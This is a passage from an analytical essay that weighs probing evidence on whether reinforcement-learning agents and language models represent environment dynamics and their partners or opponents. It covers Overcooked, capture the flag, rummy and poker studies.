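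This makes Claim 5 ambiguous for MuZero. If "model" means any learned component that predicts the consequences of actions, MuZero has one because its designers built it in, which is no evidence about what reward alone would produce. If "model" means an approximation of the transition function, the decoding studies offer only limited support, since the clearest decoded boards came from agents trained to preserve them. A plain MuZero agent with a poorly decodable state would be a candidate counterexample to the claim in this stricter sense, but a researcher would first have to rule out a weak probe, including one trained on encoded states and applied to unrolled ones.

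A claim that an agent has a model needs to specify which quantities the model predicts, for which policies, and how many steps ahead. To test which policies the model covers, a researcher can have it predict the outcomes of action sequences the agent would seldom choose, then play those sequences in the real environment and compare the results. The evidence from Guei and colleagues' Gomoku agent suggests that it models who is winning, and that this model is accurate in positions like those of its recent games and for about ten moves after a game has ended. The evidence doesn't show that the agent models the rule that the game stops when someone wins.

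## Whether agents trained with others represent them

When an agent shares its environment with others, the transition function depends partly on them. For example, whether a pot will be full ten steps from now depends on how fast the other cook works. If that speed stays fixed for the episode, it is part of the hidden state, and knowing it would help the agent predict what happens next.

Other agents are a strong test of the good regulator claim because their goals and abilities can change which action is best, but the observation does not include them and the reward does not label them. An agent that earns a point for each soup it cooks gets the same point whether or not it has inferred that its partner is slow.

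As an invented example, suppose a soup takes ten preparing actions and ten serving actions, and two cooks can do these jobs at the same time. The agent needs two steps for each action. Its partner needs one step per action at the job it does better and nine at the other. An episode lasts 400 steps, and the agent decides who does which job.

| The partner is fast at | Soups if the partner prepares | Soups if the partner serves | Soups if the agent does everything |
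|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Serving | 4 | 20 | 10 |

An agent that can't tell the partners apart averages at most 12 soups, while one that can tell them apart makes 20. Claim 4 therefore requires a good agent's memory to distinguish these two kinds of partner. That takes only one bit, so a probe for both exact speeds could fail on an agent that plays perfectly.

### Landmarks and flags

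Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks, one each, without colliding. Each agent saw its own position and velocity and where the landmarks and the other agents were, and its network had no memory.

At each of the 25 steps in an episode, Matiisen and colleagues used a linear probe to predict from one agent's activations which landmark another agent would finally cover. From the first hidden layer, the probe predicted correctly 50–70% of the time on new episodes, compared with 33% by chance. It was less accurate from the second hidden layer and the raw observation, and no better than chance from the agent's actions. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to model each other's intentions.

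A simpler explanation is that the probe only detected which agent was close to which landmark. It beat chance at the first step, before the other agents had shown any intention by moving, and an agent's nearest landmark is a good guess at its destination. A linear probe can't compute distances from raw coordinates, but a hidden layer can help with that even if its weights are random. The study's baselines include neither an untrained network nor a nearest-landmark rule, so they can't rule this explanation out.

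The agents also found a way to coordinate without inferring anything. Under the standard training method, each one developed a favourite landmark. In one run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes, so a probe could predict its goal almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. (To avoid this, Matiisen and colleagues ran the main probes on agents whose order they had shuffled in every training episode.) They then paired each agent with two scripted partners that went to fixed landmarks, leaving one free. The table shows how often, in per cent, the team covered all three landmarks.

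| | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65 | 42 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 28 | 75 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 5 | 2 | 78 |

Three trained agents together succeeded 48% of the time. With scripted partners, each agent did better than that when the free landmark was its favourite and almost always failed when it was its least favourite. Whatever these agents had learned about their partners was a fixed convention in the weights, which doesn't help with unfamiliar partners. Shuffling the order of the agents during training made them about equally successful with trained and scripted partners.

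Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, probed much more skilled agents. These agents played capture the flag in teams of two, on a new map each game, using only the view on their own screens, and won more often than strong human players. The researchers used linear probes on the agent's memory to answer 200 yes-or-no questions, such as "Did I see my teammate recently?". They scored the probes by *AUC*, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which is 50% for guessing.

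The AUC for decoding whether both flags were lying away from their bases was 91%, compared with 70% for an agent trained by self-play. One of the paper's self-play baselines had only the match result as its reward and learned nothing. If the 70% comes from that baseline, it is roughly what can be decoded from a network that hasn't learned the game. The researchers also found a neuron that was active only while the agent's teammate held the flag. This information was spread over many neurons after 45,000 games and concentrated in this one by about 200,000. Facts about the flags, which are immediately useful, became decodable before facts about the teammate.

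Jaderberg and colleagues credit this knowledge purely to reinforcement learning, but training also included extra objectives, including predicting rewards. The screen also shows the flag's status, so in a team of two, an agent that sees that its team has the flag and isn't carrying it can deduce that its teammate is. They don't report editing the neuron to test whether the agent used it. The questions are about momentary events, so the probes don't show whether an agent had noticed how good its teammate was.

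### Cooks who can direct their partners

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of that question so far in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn reward for each soup they deliver. They used PPO to train a standard recurrent network with 128 memory units on reward, which early in training included bonuses for steps such as putting onions in the pot. The agent had no component or extra objective for modelling its partner.

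The partners were pretrained and did not learn. Each could prepare ingredients or serve soup. The researchers set the waiting time between actions separately for the two jobs, from 1 to 9 steps in training. The agent always waited 2 steps between actions, and one of its actions set its partner's job.

This agent delivered more soup with new partners in five kitchen layouts than a network without memory or a recurrent agent trained with a single partner. It also matched partners more closely to the jobs they did better.

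Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory, averaged over the episode up to a given step. At the first step the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the agent gained experience with its partner.

In the decisive comparison, an agent trained with the same variety of partners but could not choose their jobs, and its memory revealed much less about their speeds. I would expect this if training on reward leads an agent to remember a fact about its partner only when it can act on that fact. Such an agent could still take over a slow partner's work, but it could do so by looking at whether the pot is full, without remembering anything about the partner.

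Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison somewhat. The researchers switched the uncontrolled partner from one job to the other partway through, so that the agent could experience both. Before the switch, the agent had no evidence about the partner's speed at the second job, so no probe could have found it. The agent with control chose its partner's job according to how fast the partner seemed, so a probe could use that choice to predict which job the partner was better at. The agent would still have had to work out which job suited its partner, but that is less than knowing both speeds. Comparing only episodes in which the agent had made the same assignments would help distinguish a representation of the speeds from a representation of the agent's own choice.

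The agent trained with one partner fits less neatly. It revealed more about new partners' speeds than the agent with varied partners and no control, although it had never had a reason to tell partners apart. Perhaps faster partners cause different events, which leave traces in an agent's memory unless training teaches it to discard them. Lambrechts and colleagues' networks lost information about irrelevant variables as they trained, which suggests that such discarding does happen.

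The probe's only baseline is also weak. The study includes neither an untrained network nor a count of the partner's recent actions as baselines. The training and test sets contained the same partners in different episodes, so a probe might have learned to recognise individual partners instead of measuring their speed. For each layout, the researchers kept the best of five training runs, so the results don't show how often training produces such a memory.

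To see whether the agent could revise its view of a partner, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained another agent with partners that sometimes changed during an episode. In the test, a partner that was fast at serving replaced one that was fast at preparing after 300 steps. Soup production recovered after the change, and the agent moved the new partner mostly to serving. The agent's memory also shifted towards the region it normally occupied with partners of the new type. The agent must have been responding to its partner's behaviour, although it might have needed only one bit of information about which job was going better.

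They also trained a blind version, inspired by the blind navigation agents, with partners that made random moves at different rates. It sensed only its own square, its orientation and what it was holding. With six new partners in each layout, it delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a blind recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory. The paper presents this as partner modelling in blind agents, but it reports only soup deliveries, not probe results. A blind agent needs memory just to keep track of the kitchen, which could explain why it outperformed the memoryless network. It may have outperformed the single-partner agent because varied training taught it a routine that works tolerably with anyone.

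None of these experiments edited the agents' activations. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest that future work could start an agent with the memory from an earlier episode with the same partner to see whether it adapts faster. Their evidence comes from one game, although they expect the result to hold in others.

### Guessing a rummy opponent's hand

Opponents have reasons to hide information that cooks might share. In Indian rummy, two players each hold 13 cards and try to arrange them into sequences and sets. On each turn, a player takes either the top card of the face-up pile, which the opponent sees, or an unseen card from the deck, and then discards one face up.

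*IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) trained a network for this game that beat the strongest search-based program in 53.9% of games. Mohan then used the network's activations from 6,000 games to train and test a linear probe that predicts which of the 52 cards the opponent holds. No game was split between the training and test data. The baseline was card counting, which treats every card not visible elsewhere as equally likely to be in the opponent's hand. The last column shows how many of the 13 cards that each method rated most likely were in the opponent's hand.

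| Method | AUC | Cards found, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.500 | 3.2 |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 4.8 |
| Probe of the network | 0.744 | 6.1 |

The AUC for identifying the opponent's cards was 0.744, but ruling out the visible cards is enough to get most of the improvement over guessing. At most 3.4 points of AUC can therefore be credited to the network. Recall (the share of the opponent's cards found) improved more, by 9.9 points, or a little over one extra card.

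This is the right kind of baseline, but it could be stronger. When the opponent takes the seven of hearts from the face-up pile, that card stays in the opponent's hand until it is discarded, yet the baseline treats it like any other unseen card. The network's input lists the opponent's pickups and discards separately, so a linear probe of the input could use them directly. Mohan did not run that probe or probe an untrained network. The network has no memory and sees no private information about its opponent, so Mohan's probe can show only that the network uses the public record better than card counting does.

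The network also learned from more than reward. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained to copy moves from 10,000 games played by a program that tracks its opponent's draws and discards. Another version, trained from scratch, eventually played about as well. Probing that version would show whether the extra card came from the copied games.

### What language models encode, report and do

A probe can also find a belief that has little effect on play. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared what a probe could decode from language models playing games with hidden information, what the models reported when asked, and what they did. The models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, were trained on text and general instruction-following, so the study gives little evidence about what reward alone produces. It is still the best demonstration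 of how far decoded beliefs, reported beliefs and actions can diverge.

The games were a repeated game with two actions against an opponent with a hidden strategy, a form of poker, and a word game in which one player secretly doesn't know the word. Linear probes of the model's internal states identified the hidden variable more accurately than the model's own answers did in four of five tests. Sobotka and colleagues also trained a linear probe directly on the game information in the prompt, a comparison missing from the rummy study. This probe came close to the internal one only for the opponent's strategy, which is nearly a count of past actions. It stayed near chance for quantities that require more computation, such as the game's equilibrium, so the networks had computed something from the record.

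The agents rarely made good use of their beliefs. In the repeated game, choosing the best reply to the decoded belief would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. For Llama, doing so would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over its own play.

That figure overstates how much the failure has to do with beliefs. The researchers drew payoffs at random, and if the draws are independent, then in half of all such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. The best choice in those games doesn't depend on beliefs about the opponent, so a model that chooses badly has failed to compare payoffs. The models also favoured the letter A, often giving the best action a probability above 0.9 if it was labelled A and much less if it was labelled B.

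When Sobotka and colleagues edited the activations along the probe's direction in the repeated game, the model's play moved towards what it would do against the targeted opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, the effect on gpt-oss was close to chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the actions far more than editing the activations did, but didn't reliably raise payoffs. Newer models may differ, as the gap between GPT-5.4 mini's stated beliefs and its actions largely closed in games with two actions, though not in games with three.

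Good play is also a poor guide to what a model has inferred. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) has language models guess or evade an opponent's choices over 50 rounds. It distinguishes the probability of the opponent's next action, the opponent's own expectation about the player, and the opponent's full internal state. One of its opponents repeats its action after a win and changes it after a loss. If an opponent followed that rule strictly, a player could win every round by remembering only the last one, without estimating what the opponent expects.

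*Emergent World Beliefs*, by Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), trained a transformer, without reward, to fill in missing parts of records of over two million simulated poker hands. A small nonlinear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, and another predicted that player's chance of winning with a correlation of 0.59. The rank follows from cards in the input, and neither probe tested for an opponent's cards. The results therefore concern what a network learns about a player's own hand through prediction, and they are not evidence that agents trained with others represent them.

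### When a partner is worth remembering

The cooking experiments come closest to testing Claim 4 against the unconditional slogan that every good controller must model the whole system it acts in, because they varied whether knowledge of the partner was useful while keeping the game the same. If the slogan were true, a skilled agent would model its partner's speed even when it couldn't use that information. Partner speed was less decodable from agents that had no control over their partners. This is evidence against the slogan, though it doesn't prove that those agents lacked the information.

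In an appendix, Mon-Williams and colleagues mention a more striking case, in which they made the agent itself faster and it settled on a policy that didn't depend on its partner's properties. They give no scores or probe results for this agent, so the case suggests a possible counterexample to Claim 5 but doesn't yet establish one.

Claim 4 sets only a minimum for what a competent agent remembers, so it is consistent with the single-partner agent holding extra information and with the language models not using everything a probe can read.

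Agents trained with partners on reward have not yet been tested with edits like those made to the Sokoban agents. Suppose a researcher changed the cooking agent's memory so that the probe read "fast at serving" while the agent's partner was fast at preparing. If the agent relies on this part of its memory, it should make the wrong assignment at first and then correct it, since the partner's real speed has not changed.
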